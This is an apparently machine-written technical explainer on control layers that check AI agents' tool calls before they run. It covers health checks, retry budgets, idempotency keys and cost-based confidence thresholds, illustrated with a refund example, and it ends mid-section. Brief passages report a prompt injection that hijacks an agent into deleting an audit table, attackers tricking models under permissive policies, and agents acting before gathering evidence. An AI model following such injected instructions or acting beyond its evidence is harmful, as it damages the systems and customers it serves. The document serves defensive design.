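# Pre-approval checks for AI agent tool calls: dependency health, data freshness, retry budgets, confidence thresholds and business constraints

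## What is checked before an agent's tool call runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking up an order, changing a booking or sending a payment. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments, and other software carries out the request. An engineer can place a control layer between the model and its tools to decide whether each proposed call may run. Each check the layer makes on a proposed call is called a gate.

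One gate may check whether the service behind the tool is working, and another may check whether the data the agent relied on is still accurate. Others count how many times the call has already been sent, estimate how likely it is to be right, or compare it with the organisation's rules.

The running example is a customer-service agent that read a customer's order earlier in a conversation and now proposes a $180 refund on that order through a payments service.

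### The path of the call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard, describes the sequence. The client, the program that runs the conversation with the model, requests a list of tools from a server. Each tool has a name, usually a description, and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The model picks a tool, and the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments (here, a refund function, the order number and the amount). The server turns these into a request to the payments service. The service moves the money or fails to, and the result returns through the server and client to the model.

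The standard defines two kinds of error. A protocol error indicates a problem with the request or the server, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error indicates a failure inside the tool, such as an invalid date or a breach of a business rule, and describes it in terms the model can use to correct its next attempt.

*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) distinguishes a definite failure, in which the supplier certifies that it did not perform the effect, from an unknown outcome, in which the supplier may have acted but the caller has no acceptable response. The caller cannot tell from a timeout alone which of the two has happened. If the refund request times out, the customer may already have the $180.

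A tool call can also return "success" when the action was wrong. Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives the example of a customer who wants to change their delivery address. Someone mistypes the account number in the support ticket as 132 instead of 123, and the agent changes the wrong customer's record. The customer database accepts the change without an error because it has no record of which account the customer meant. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally, as a case in which the agent can emit a well-formed operation, the tool can dispatch it and the backend can return success, with each part meeting only its own requirements.

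### Why the check sits before the effect and outside the model

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists seven points at which software could intervene: plan formation, context retrieval, tool selection, argument generation, action commit, the return of the output, and the sealing of the audit record. Action commit, when the call crosses into the outside system, is the last point at which a control layer can stop the call without having to compensate for it afterwards. The $180 refund can be stopped before commit by not sending the message, but reversing it after commit means getting the money back from the customer.

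*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks for a summary of customer feedback, but a planted instruction hijacks the model, which then issues a database command that deletes an audit table. Monitoring software would record the command only after the attempt, so logging cannot prevent it.

Tallam concedes that checking this late has a drawback. At commit, the control layer has a function name and some arguments but little information about what the agent was trying to achieve.

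Placing the check outside the model can make it more reliable, because a coded rule gives the same decision for the same inputs every time. Training makes good behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee any single output, as Uchibeke (2026) argues in *Before the Tool Call*. Uchibeke tested this with a $5,000 bounty for attackers. Attackers who faced a permissive policy managed to trick the model 74.6% of the time, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive policy enforced in code. However, Uchibeke designed the layer being tested, and a restrictive policy can stop every attack partly by refusing many calls, so the result doesn't show how the policy affects legitimate calls.

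A model can judge a proposed action correctly when asked and still act too soon when it has to gather the evidence itself. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses (the programs that run a model in a loop and pass on its tool calls). Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness was right in 97.7% of cases when it only had to judge whether to allow, block or defer a fixed proposed action. When it had to gather the facts itself and then take one action, it acted before it had the required evidence in 38.8% of the episodes in which it acted. Across the ten combinations of model and harness, this rate ranged from 37.0% to 66.9%.

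The two kinds of task used different cases, which could explain some of the gap. But three combinations also ran on identical cases, and there the models scored at least 95% as judges and at most 52% as agents. Nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time once they had the evidence. The cases were synthetic, but outside software is well placed to catch this failure because it can check whether the agent has read the order without relying on the agent's judgment.

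The model's conversation may also lack relevant facts, for example that the payments service has been failing for other customers, or that a human colleague refunded the same order two minutes ago.

"Outside the model" means outside the model that proposes the call, so the checker can also be a model. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, in which code checks whatever can be determined from the tool records (dates, amounts, counts) and a separate model estimates the rest, such as whether the customer actually requested the action. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only when the separate model puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. A flagged proposal goes back to the agent with feedback, and the agent may revise it a limited number of times. After that, the next proposal runs unchecked, so JevAct does not guarantee that a bad call is stopped.

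### Five questions about one refund

An engineer can put the five conditions to the $180 refund as plain questions.

- Is the payments service working? The gate needs records of recent errors, timeouts and response times for this dependency, the word for any service, database or interface that a call needs in order to succeed.
- Does what the agent read about the order still hold? The gate needs the time of the read, the version of the record at that time, and a way to look at the record now.
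- Has this refund gone out before, and may it go out again? The gate needs a count of attempts, a limit on them (the retry budget), and an identifier that ties every attempt to the same refund.
- How likely is it that this is the right refund? The gate needs a probability, along with past results that show how often calls with that probability turned out to be correct.
- Do the shop's rules allow it? The gate needs the rules as code, together with the facts they refer to.

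Some checks enforce business rules. Uchibeke's specification, for example, includes a refund policy that denies the call if the amount exceeds a per-transaction limit, the currency is unsupported, or the reason code is not approved. *LedgerAgent* (2026) traces a case from a retail benchmark in which a customer wanted the $989.70 refund for a returned tablet sent to a Mastercard. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy did not permit a refund to the other card. The gate intercepted the proposed write and returned the reason to the model, and the run succeeded.

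Passing one check doesn't mean the others will pass. The payments service can be healthy while the order record is an hour out of date. A 95% probability that the customer is owed $180 doesn't show whether an earlier attempt that timed out has already paid it.

### The possible outcomes

The control layer must use these answers to choose a single outcome for the call. Proceed means the call runs. Retry means it does not run now but may be tried again after a wait or a fresh read, for example when a payments service has been returning errors for the past minute. Quarantine means the control layer holds the call, without running or repeating it, until someone has investigated its state. Escalate means a person or a more capable reviewer decides. Block means the control layer refuses the call and gives the agent a reason.

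Quarantine, the least familiar of these, exists because some outcomes are unknown. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) distinguishes what happened from what the calling software has observed, which can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". It then describes how acting on an "unknown" outcome can go wrong. If the software sends the $180 refund again and the first attempt had worked, the customer receives $360. If it assumes success and closes the case, the customer may receive nothing. If it tries to reverse the refund, it may take back $180 that never arrived. Each of these actions relies on a guess about whether the refund went through, which the payments service may be able to confirm.

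*HGC* (2026) extends the hold beyond the uncertain call. The host must also stop any other action that the uncertainty could affect until somebody resolves it. By default, this means every governed action in the same run. An authorised person can make exceptions, and deliberately repeating the call needs a new authorisation.

Systems name and divide the possible outcomes of a check differently. The permission function in *Agentao* (2026) returns allow, prompt or deny. AEGIS has allow, block and pending, where pending means a human reviewer decides. Uchibeke's specification has allow, deny and escalate, although the reference implementation did not yet include escalation. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) applies the term "quarantine" to the outputs of a call whose success was discovered late, rather than to the call itself.

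Tallam's list is the longest, adding six interventions to allow and deny: pause, escalate, narrow (proceed with fewer permissions), modify (rewrite the arguments), defer (wait until a condition holds) and rollback. Defer is close to retry as defined above. Narrow and modify have no counterpart among the five outcomes, since both let a changed version of the action go ahead. Rollback applies only after an action has had an effect.

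The split seems to depend on which problem each designer had in mind. If the concern is permission, it is enough to allow a call, deny it or ask a person. If replies can get lost, being able to hold a call until its state is known also matters. A refund agent faces both problems, so it needs all four options.

### Two ways to be wrong, and what each costs

A gate can stop a call that would have been correct and safe (a false block) or let through a call that should not have run (a missed bad call). With the refund, a false block leaves a customer without money they are owed, while a missed bad call might pay the wrong person or pay the right person twice.

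In tests, AEGIS stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries that contained a pattern common in attacks. JevAct checks hand-offs, in which an agent transfers a customer to a human or gives up. On airline tasks, this check flagged 26% of hand-offs in episodes the agent had otherwise solved, and the researchers switched it off for those tasks.

Escalating a tool call to a person does not guarantee that the person will catch the problem, because people make the same errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent each saw one approval prompt that the experimenters had swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116. The company was testing its own product in an artificial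 setting, but those limitations are unlikely to account for 910 approvals.

How much harm an error does depends on what the call does. Issuing the refund changes the shop's records, unlike reading the order. Lin and colleagues call an action like the refund a consequential action, and JevAct checks only writes and hand-offs, letting other calls through. The gate in *KAIJU* (2026) grades impact as 0 for a read, 1 for a write and 2 for a deletion. The tool's author sets the grade, so the model cannot lower it.

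An MCP server can label its tools as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat with the same arguments) and open-world (in contact with outside parties). A tool with no labels is treated as a potentially destructive write that is unsafe to repeat. But a server can attach a false label, and a March 2026 blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) states that the labels are hints and enforce nothing. The post also warns against judging a tool in isolation. A tool that only searches emails becomes dangerous in a session where the agent can also send what it finds to a stranger.

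Writes are usually divided next by whether someone can undo their effects. Tallam sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and a sent email belongs to the last group. Trofimov and Novikov think a single scale from reversible to irreversible is too coarse. Deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so a repeat is harmless even if the deletion is permanent. Adding $180 to a balance is easy to reverse, but repeating the call without checking whether the first one worked can add the money twice. For a retry decision, whether the call is safe to repeat can therefore matter more than whether someone can undo it.

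Irreversible calls appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface and classified 0.8% as irreversible; 80% of all sampled calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. These figures are only a rough guide, because a model classified the calls, nearly half came from software engineering, and Anthropic could not see what customers' own systems did downstream. At that rate, about 8 in 1,000 ordinary calls would be irreversible, while a gate that wrongly stopped 1.2% of good calls, as in the AEGIS result, would halt about 12. This is a fair argument for reserving the strictest checks for the few irreversible calls.

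How well such checks work is harder to establish because each kind of evidence has limits. Theory can identify the outcome with the smallest loss, but only if someone supplies the failure rates and the loss from each error. Experiments can compare the same tasks with and without a gate, as the JevAct tests did across eleven models, but they usually use simulated customers and invented records. Product documents are good evidence of what a vendor has built and advises, but the vendor has often made or commissioned any measurements in them. Incident reports describe real losses but rarely count the calls that went right, so nobody can work out a failure rate from them.

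## Theory: measuring dependency health and limiting retries

The control layer has to estimate from recent calls whether the payments service will answer the next refund request. Engineers developed the usual methods for web services, where one program may make thousands of calls a minute. An agent may call a tool only six times an hour, and one of those calls may pay a customer $180.

### Signals of health

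The basic measure of a dependency's health is its error rate over a recent window of calls. resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, a manual page for a Java library that handles failing services, describes a count-based window, which holds the last N calls, and a time-based window, which holds every call from the last N seconds. For a tool that agents seldom use, the count-based window can contain results that are hours old, and the time-based window can be nearly empty.

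Measured health also depends on which errors count as failures. The library counts every exception unless an engineer configures it differently. If the payments service rejects a refund because the order number doesn't exist, the agent's request is at fault, and counting the error would make a healthy service look unhealthy.

A run of consecutive timeouts is a quicker signal. If 10% of calls normally fail, and fail independently, the chance that three given calls all fail is 1 in 1,000 (0.1³), so three timeouts in a row are good evidence of an outage. But if half of the calls are failing, three given calls all fail only one time in eight, so this signal often misses partial failures.

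Latency can reveal trouble before calls fail outright, so resilience4j also tracks the share of slow calls. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's book on running reliable services, describes a system with 1,000 worker threads that handles 1,000 requests a second, each taking a tenth of a second. If 5% of requests start to hang until a 100-second deadline, those requests alone would need 5,000 threads, and the system would fail 80.4% of all requests. Average latency may not reveal the cause, so Google advises looking at the whole distribution.

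*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout to match, which in that case is the response time that 99.9% of calls beat. If the timeout for a refund is too short, it adds a false error to the health record and leaves the shop not knowing whether a payment that was going through normally was completed.

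All these signals depend on real traffic. The control layer can also send test calls on a schedule, known as active probes. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, suggests either repeating an operation that failed or calling a health-check function. Only the health check suits a payments service, because repeating a failed refund could pay someone. But a health check can pass while the refund function is broken, so probes can't replace the record of real calls.

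### The circuit breaker's three states

A circuit breaker turns these signals into a decision. It sits in front of one dependency and stops calls to it after too many recent failures. These are the steps with resilience4j's default settings:

1. **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker records how each one ends.
2. **Closed to open.** Once the breaker has at least 100 results and 50% or more are failures, it opens.
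3. **Open.** The breaker refuses every call immediately, without contacting the service, for 60 seconds.
4. **Open to half-open.** After the wait, the breaker lets ten trial calls through and refuses any others until those ten finish.
5. **Half-open to closed or open.** If fewer than 50% of the trial calls fail, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. Otherwise it opens again and the wait restarts.

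The half-open state protects a service that has only partly recovered and might fail again under full traffic. Microsoft's version of the last step is stricter, because a single failed trial call reopens the breaker. That can keep a working service out of use. If 10% of calls normally fail and the breaker needs ten successes in a row, it will reopen 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 0.16% under the 50% rule.

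Trial calls are real calls, so where the same service handles order lookups and refunds, it would be sensible to use lookups for the trials. A failed lookup does no harm, but if a refund times out, someone has to trace the payment.

### Too few calls to judge

A breaker with a short window often mistakes bad luck for an outage. Suppose the payments service has a true error rate of 10% and the breaker opens at 50%. With a window of four calls, two errors are enough. The chance of two or more is

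1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052,

or about 5%. With a window of 20 calls it takes ten errors, and the chance falls to about 7 in a million.

The 5% false alarm rate applies to every window, so over 25 separate windows of four calls, the chance of at least one false trip is about 74%. These figures are only a guide because they assume that failures are independent, and real failures often come in bursts.

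An agent that rarely uses a tool can't collect enough results to judge the tool's health in a useful time. At one payments call every ten minutes, it needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to collect 20 results and nearly 17 hours to collect resilience4j's default minimum of 100. An outage could begin and end in that time without the breaker opening. With a 60-second window, the breaker would never reach its minimum number of calls, so it would stay closed even if every recorded call had failed.

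Splitting traffic between many callers has the same effect. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, the AWS engineer Marc Brooker simulated 100 independent clients, each keeping its own failure record. Their circuit breakers began to trip at about half the failure rate he had set as the threshold. When he divided the same traffic among 1,000 clients, the early tripping got worse.

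Sharing health records between agents helps a great deal. Fifty agents that each call the payments service once every ten minutes together produce 20 results in four minutes. An agent making its first refund of the day can benefit from failures that other agents met a minute earlier. In an example where an order service calls a payment service, AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* uses a database table for the breaker's state.

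Brooker warns that sharing adds a lot of complexity when clients have to find and talk to each other. That objection seems weaker here, because a control layer that already handles every agent's calls can keep the record. The bigger danger is that one agent's problem spreads to the rest. If an agent has an expired password and keeps retrying, its errors could open the breaker for the other forty-nine, unless the control layer doesn't count errors that the caller caused.

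### How retries multiply load

The simplest response to a failed call is to send it again. Let *f* be the chance that an attempt fails and *n* the most attempts allowed. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first failed (probability *f*), the third only if the first two failed (*f*²), and so on. The expected number of attempts is therefore

1 + *f* + *f*² + … + *f*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *f*ⁿ) / (1 − *f*),

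and it equals *n* when every attempt fails. The chance that the call still hasn't succeeded at the end is *f*ⁿ. With at most three attempts:

| Failure rate per attempt | Expected attempts | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2.71 | 72.9% |
| 100% | 3 | 100% |

When 10% of calls fail, allowing up to two retries per call adds 11% to the load and recovers nearly all the failed calls, but in a total outage the same retries triple the load without recovering any.

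The formula treats *f* as fixed, but retries can raise it. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later on top of the next 10,100, so it must then reject 200. The excess keeps growing, and the server may crash. Even if new traffic then falls to 9,000 requests a second, the retries can keep the server overloaded.

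Layers of software make this much worse, because each one may retry independently. Suppose the model proposes a refund up to three times, the tool server tries each proposal three times, and the payments library inside that server tries each of those three times. One refund can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to a service that is already failing. AWS gives a figure of 243 calls for five layers with three tries each.

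AWS generally advises retrying at a single point in the stack. Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the same book, places that point in the layer directly above the one that rejected the request. When that layer stops retrying, it returns an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry" to everything above it. A gate that counts attempts can miss retries made below it. If the model proposes one call and the payments library sends the request three times, the gate counts one attempt. An engineer has to turn off the library's retries or have the library report them.

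### Spacing retries out

Backoff makes the caller wait longer after each failure, and jitter makes the wait random. AWS's *Retry behavior*, the reference page for the company's client libraries, gives this formula:

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, base × 2^retry)

The retry number starts at 0. The base is 50 milliseconds for brief faults and one second when the service returns a throttling error. After a brief fault, the first retry waits between 0 and 50 milliseconds and the second between 0 and 100. Without the random factor, clients that failed at the same moment would all retry at the same moment.

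Backoff spreads calls out but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. Brooker argues in *What is Backoff For?* that it helps with a short spike, but helps in a long overload only if it reduces the total work, which depends on the callers. An agent that waits for each tool result before continuing will make fewer calls if each one takes longer. But when a thousand agents are each started by a different customer, new customers keep arriving while earlier agents wait, as on a website. A shop with many agents therefore needs a limit on the number of retries as well as a delay between them.

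### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits how many times failed requests can be retried. Google allows each request at most three attempts, because a request that has reached three overloaded servers will probably reach another on the fourth try. It also lets each client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of that client's requests. In Google's worst case, the three-attempt limit alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its normal level, and adding the 10% rule reduces that to about 1.1 times.

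Finagle, an open-source library from Twitter, allows retries equal to 20% of requests, plus at least 10 retries a second (Oliver, 2016, *Retry Budgets*). Unused retry credit expires after 10 seconds.

Brooker prefers a token bucket, which ties retries to recent successes. In his example, quoted in a 2022 post on jmason.ie, each successful call adds 0.1 of a token to a bucket of limited size. Each retry uses one token, so it takes ten successes to allow one retry. When few calls fail, the bucket stays full and every failed call gets its retries, but as failures become common, retries drop to about a tenth of the number of successes.

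AWS builds a similar bucket into its client libraries. It holds 500 tokens, and a retry after a brief fault removes 14. A first-try success adds one token, and a successful retry puts back only the tokens it removed. AWS raised the number removed from 5 to 14 so that retries would stop sooner in a long outage. It introduced the change as an option in May 2026 and made the new behaviour the default on 10 November 2026.

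The prices determine the failure rate at which the bucket starts to drain. With three attempts, a call succeeds first time with probability 1 − *f* and adds one token. Success on the second attempt changes nothing overall. Success on the third loses 14 tokens, and failure on all three loses 28. Gains and losses balance when

1 − *f* = 14*f*²(1 − *f*) + 28*f*³,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.22, in line with the 22% that AWS states. Below that rate the budget has no lasting effect.

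To compare these budgets, suppose the payments service goes down completely for ten minutes. A hundred agents each try one new refund a minute, so there are 1,000 first attempts. Each refund can be attempted up to three times.

| Retry policy | Calls sent during the outage |
|---|---|
| No retries | 1,000 |
| Three attempts, no budget | 3,000 |
| Retries below 10% of all requests | about 1,100 |
| One shared bucket of 100 tokens, one token per retry | 1,100 |
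| 20% of requests plus 10 retries a second | 3,000 |
| One shared bucket of 500 tokens, 14 tokens per retry | 1,035 |
| The same 500-token bucket, one for each agent | 3,000 |

The shared 100-token bucket starts full. Fifty refunds, each retried twice, empty it in about 30 seconds. Because no calls succeed, the bucket doesn't refill, and only first attempts are sent after that.

Two of the budgets block none of the retries. Finagle's minimum of 10 retries a second suits a busy web service, but it allows 600 a minute, and these agents would make only 200. AWS's bucket has no effect when each agent has its own, because an agent starts with 500 tokens and needs only 280 for its 20 retries. AWS says that processes don't share the budget, so this would happen by default in a shop that runs each agent as a separate process. Brooker's simulation showed the same weakness, with many small clients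 each drawing on its own full bucket. A shop whose agents each make few calls should keep one shared budget in the control layer.

### Does a breaker make partial failures worse?

In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker objects that modern services often fail only in part, and a circuit breaker turns that into a complete failure. In his example, a database stores customers A–H on one machine, I–R on a second and S–Z on a third, and requests from many customers named Aaron overload the first machine. If the breaker opens, Jane and Tracy lose a service that was working for them, and if it stays closed, it helps no one.

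Similarly, if a payments service lost its connection to one card network, a shared breaker would stop refunds to every customer.

One answer is to use a separate breaker for each card network, and Microsoft warns against using one breaker for resources that can fail independently. But the shop then has to know how the payments service is divided internally, and Brooker thinks that callers mostly don't know this and shouldn't. Dividing the records also brings back the small-sample problem, because with four networks of equal traffic, each breaker gets only a quarter of the calls.

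Some of Brooker's readers suggested using the breaker only to stop retries. First attempts always go through, so Jane and Tracy still get served, and the extra load from retries disappears when failures are high. Brooker calls this a nice approach but says the breaker may keep switching retries on and off. His token bucket changes more gradually and seemed to do better at low failure rates, though it adds some extra load at high ones. AWS also prefers the bucket, because a breaker's sudden changes are hard to test and can slow recovery.

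For reads, such as looking up an order, this seems right. The case is weaker for refunds. In an outage where requests time out, every first attempt adds another refund that may or may not have gone through. If the breaker refuses a refund, the request is never sent, so the refund can't have gone through. This is a reason to put a full breaker in front of writes that are unsafe to repeat, even though some customers will wait for refunds that would have succeeded.

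### Whether any retry is permitted

A retry budget limits how many retries the payments service receives, but the shop can't use it to determine whether a refund that timed out is safe to send again.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a method for testing how agents respond to timeouts, give a rule for when a retry is justified. One of two things must be true:

- The retry carries a valid idempotency key. This is an identifier, sent with the original request, that makes the receiver carry out repeats only once.
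- The caller has proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later.

They also state the rule formally. Let W be the set of all situations consistent with what the caller has seen and what the service guarantees. A retry is admissible if

ProtectedReplay, or for every *w* in W: Terminal(*w*) and EffectFree(*w*).

ProtectedReplay is the key condition. Terminal means the first attempt has finished, and EffectFree means it changed nothing. Both must hold in every possible situation for an unprotected retry, so a single situation in which the money moved, or still might, rules one out. If the evidence contradicts the guarantees, leaving no possible situations in W, the condition would be true by default. Liu and colleagues therefore require the caller to reject the contradiction rather than treat it as permission.

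Now suppose the $180 refund times out. The agent checks the list of refunds and finds nothing. The first attempt may have failed for good, it may still be running, or it may have paid the customer without appearing on the list yet. What the customer ends up with depends on the next step:

| Next step | First attempt failed | Still running, will pay | Already paid, list out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
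| Retry with the original key | $180 | $180 | $180 |
| Retry with a new key or none | $180 | $360 | $360 |
| Don't retry | $0 | $180 | $180 |

The shop can't tell which column it is in, and only the first row is right in all three columns. The table assumes that the service would accept a second refund on the order. The question doesn't arise in systems built so that repeating a refund has no further effect.

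*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that more careful checking can't remove the need for an idempotency key if the first request might arrive arbitrarily late. If a policy relies on checking and always completes a refund within some time T when the first request never ran, it must resend the refund before T in that case. But the first request may only be delayed, and arrive so late that no check before T could have detected it. The checks then return the same results as if it had never run, so the policy resends the refund. When the original request arrives, the customer is paid twice.

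The proof doesn't apply if the service guarantees a time limit. Suppose the payments service drops any request it hasn't completed within 60 seconds, and its refund list is never more than 120 seconds out of date. The shop can then wait three minutes and check the list. If the list is empty, the request hasn't produced a refund and never will, which meets the second condition. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

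Keys are the more practical option, but they have limits. *Idempotent requests*, from the payment company Stripe's documentation, describes how they work in version 1 of its API. Once a request starts to execute, Stripe saves the response under the key and returns the same response to any repeat. It rejects a repeat whose details differ from the original. It may delete a key after 24 hours, and it then treats a request that reuses the key as new.

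For the timed-out refund, the control layer therefore has to create and store the key before the first attempt, because adding one afterwards gives no protection. After the timeout, it can send the same request with the same key if the retry budget and the breaker allow it. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describes the possible responses. If Stripe reports that the first request is still running, the caller should wait and then retry with the same key. If Stripe returns a general server error, the money may or may not have moved, and retrying with the same key will only return the saved error, so the shop has to look up the refund. After 24 hours without an answer, the shop should stop retrying with either the old key or a new one and find out what happened.

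Agents can accidentally defeat this protection. Stripe's libraries can create keys automatically, but only for retries within one library call. If the model proposes the refund again after the timeout, that separate call may get a new key. The control layer has to recognise the second proposal as the same refund and attach the original key. Building the key from the order number and the amount would achieve this, but a legitimate second $180 refund for another item in the order would get the same key. The service would then return the saved "success" and pay nothing. Tying the key to the particular refund request avoids this problem.

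The 24 hours keep running while a circuit breaker is open or a retry budget is empty. If the payments service stays down longer than that, retrying the refund is no longer safe, and the control layer should quarantine it.

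## Theory: deriving a confidence threshold from the costs of error

Suppose the control layer has estimated the probability that the $180 refund is right. It now needs a threshold, the lowest probability at which the call may proceed. The best threshold depends on the cost of a wrong refund and the cost of having someone check, so a round number such as 90% may be too high or too low.

### Proceed or ask

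Let *p* be the probability that the call is right, *c_w* the cost of a wrong action and *c_l* the cost of a review. If the call proceeds, the shop loses *c_w* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c_w*. A review costs *c_l* either way. Proceeding is at least as cheap when

(1 − *p*)*c_w* ≤ *c_l*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*.

Suppose a wrong payment costs the shop $200 (the $180 plus $20 of staff time) and a review costs $6. The threshold is then 1 − 6/200 = 0.97. If the probability that a payment is correct is 0.90, paying without a review has an expected loss of $20. With a threshold of 0.90, the shop would skip the review and lose $14 more on average than the review costs.

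DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive this threshold for language models that can either act or hand a decision to a person. The idea is much older. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of smudged print by machine as a problem of minimising expected loss. Chow's 1970 paper on the subject, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, sets out what engineers call the reject option. The machine declines to name a character if its most probable reading has a probability below 1 − *t*, where

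*t* = (cost of a reject − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading).

If a correct reading costs nothing, *t* is *c_l*/*c_w* and the two rules are the same.

Chow also proved that, for a small change in the threshold, *t* is the number of errors prevented per additional reject. With *t* = 0.03, raising the confidence threshold slightly sends about 33 more refunds to review for each wrong payment it prevents. Those 33 reviews cost about $200, as much as the wrong payment, so the shop gains nothing by raising the threshold further.

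### Adding the option to block

If the control layer can only approve a refund or send it to a person, someone has to review every doubtful refund, including those that are almost certainly wrong. If it can also block refunds, it needs a second threshold. The computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed the theory for this, called three-way decisions, in papers from 2009 onwards. Yao's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the two thresholds, alpha and beta, as tolerances for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a case.

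Both thresholds come from a table of losses. For the refund, suppose that blocking a proper refund costs the shop $40 in complaints and lost custom:

| Outcome | Refund is right | Refund is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | $0 | $200 | 200(1 − *p*) |
| Escalate | $6 | $6 | 6 |
| Block | $40 | $0 | 40*p* |

The refund proceeds when *p* is at least 0.97, because proceeding then costs no more than escalating (200(1 − *p*) ≤ 6). The control layer blocks it when *p* is below 0.15, because blocking then costs less than escalating (40*p* < 6). A person decides all other cases.

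Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, give the general derivation. Write P, E and B for the losses from proceeding, escalating and blocking, with a subscript *r* if the call is right and *w* if it is wrong. Proceeding beats escalating when

*p*P_r + (1 − *p*)P_w < *p*E_r + (1 − *p*)E_w.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the upper threshold, and comparing escalation with blocking in the same way gives the lower one:

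α = (P_w − E_w) / [(P_w − E_w) + (E_r − P_r)]

β = (E_w − B_w) / [(E_w − B_w) + (B_r − E_r)]

For the refund, α = 194/(194 + 6) = 0.97 and β = 6/(6 + 34) = 0.15. The formulas assume that, for a right call, the loss from proceeding is no greater than the loss from escalating, which is smaller than the loss from blocking. For a wrong call, the order is reversed. The formulas also require α to be larger than β. Otherwise, escalating never has the lowest expected loss, and a single threshold divides proceeding from blocking.

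The middle band shrinks as reviews get dearer:

| Cost of a review | Block below | Proceed from |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| $6 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| $12 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| $20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| $30 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Above $33.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Each extra dollar in the price of a review lowers the upper threshold by half a percentage point but raises the lower one by two and a half. If the shop raises that price because its reviewers are overloaded, much of the effect may fall on customers whose refunds it now blocks. At $20 per review, the control layer would block a refund with a 49% chance of being proper.

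By contrast, raising the cost of a wrong payment from $200 to $2,000 raises only the upper threshold, to 0.997. The lower one stays at 0.15, so more refunds go to a person but no more are blocked. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, finds the same pattern for a robot that must carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it.

The $40 is the least reliable number in the table, because a shop can time its reviews and add up its wrong payments, but it can only guess how much business it loses by refusing someone money they are owed. If the true figure were $20, the lower threshold would be 0.30, and at $100 it would be 0.06. The upper threshold would not change. Derner describes the values in the robot's loss table as a preference rather than an estimate, and it seems honest to treat the $40 the same way.

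### When the reviewer can be wrong

The table assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one. If the stronger model is right with probability *q*, the two-way threshold falls from 1 − *c_l*/*c_w* to *q* − *c_l*/*c_w*, so proceeding is worthwhile at lower confidence when the reviewer is less reliable.

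In the three-way table, a reviewer who errs 5% of the time adds 0.05 × $40 = $2 to the cost of reviewing a proper refund and 0.05 × $200 = $10 to the cost of reviewing a wrong one. Escalation then costs $8 for a proper refund and $16 for a wrong one, and the thresholds move to 0.33 and 0.96. The lower threshold more than doubles because each wrong refund the reviewer mistakenly approves costs $200.

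Shaikh's formula assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable on every case the agent escalates. That is doubtful for refunds, since a muddled order history is likely to confuse both the agent and the reviewer.

### Why the probability must be calibrated

All these thresholds depend on *p* being calibrated, meaning that calls given 90% confidence turn out right nine times in ten. If an agent overstates its chances by five percentage points, refunds it rates at 97% are right only 92% of the time. Paying one without review has an expected loss of $16, while a review costs $6.

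DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias of this kind shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. An agent that understates its chances by five percentage points would need a true probability of 1.02 to reach the 0.97 threshold, which is impossible, so it would send every proper refund to a person. Shaikh bounds the excess cost of a hand-off rule by the error in the estimated probability, and concludes that improving calibration matters more than refining the rule.

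The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts past calls into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of calls. Here is an invented record of 200 refunds:

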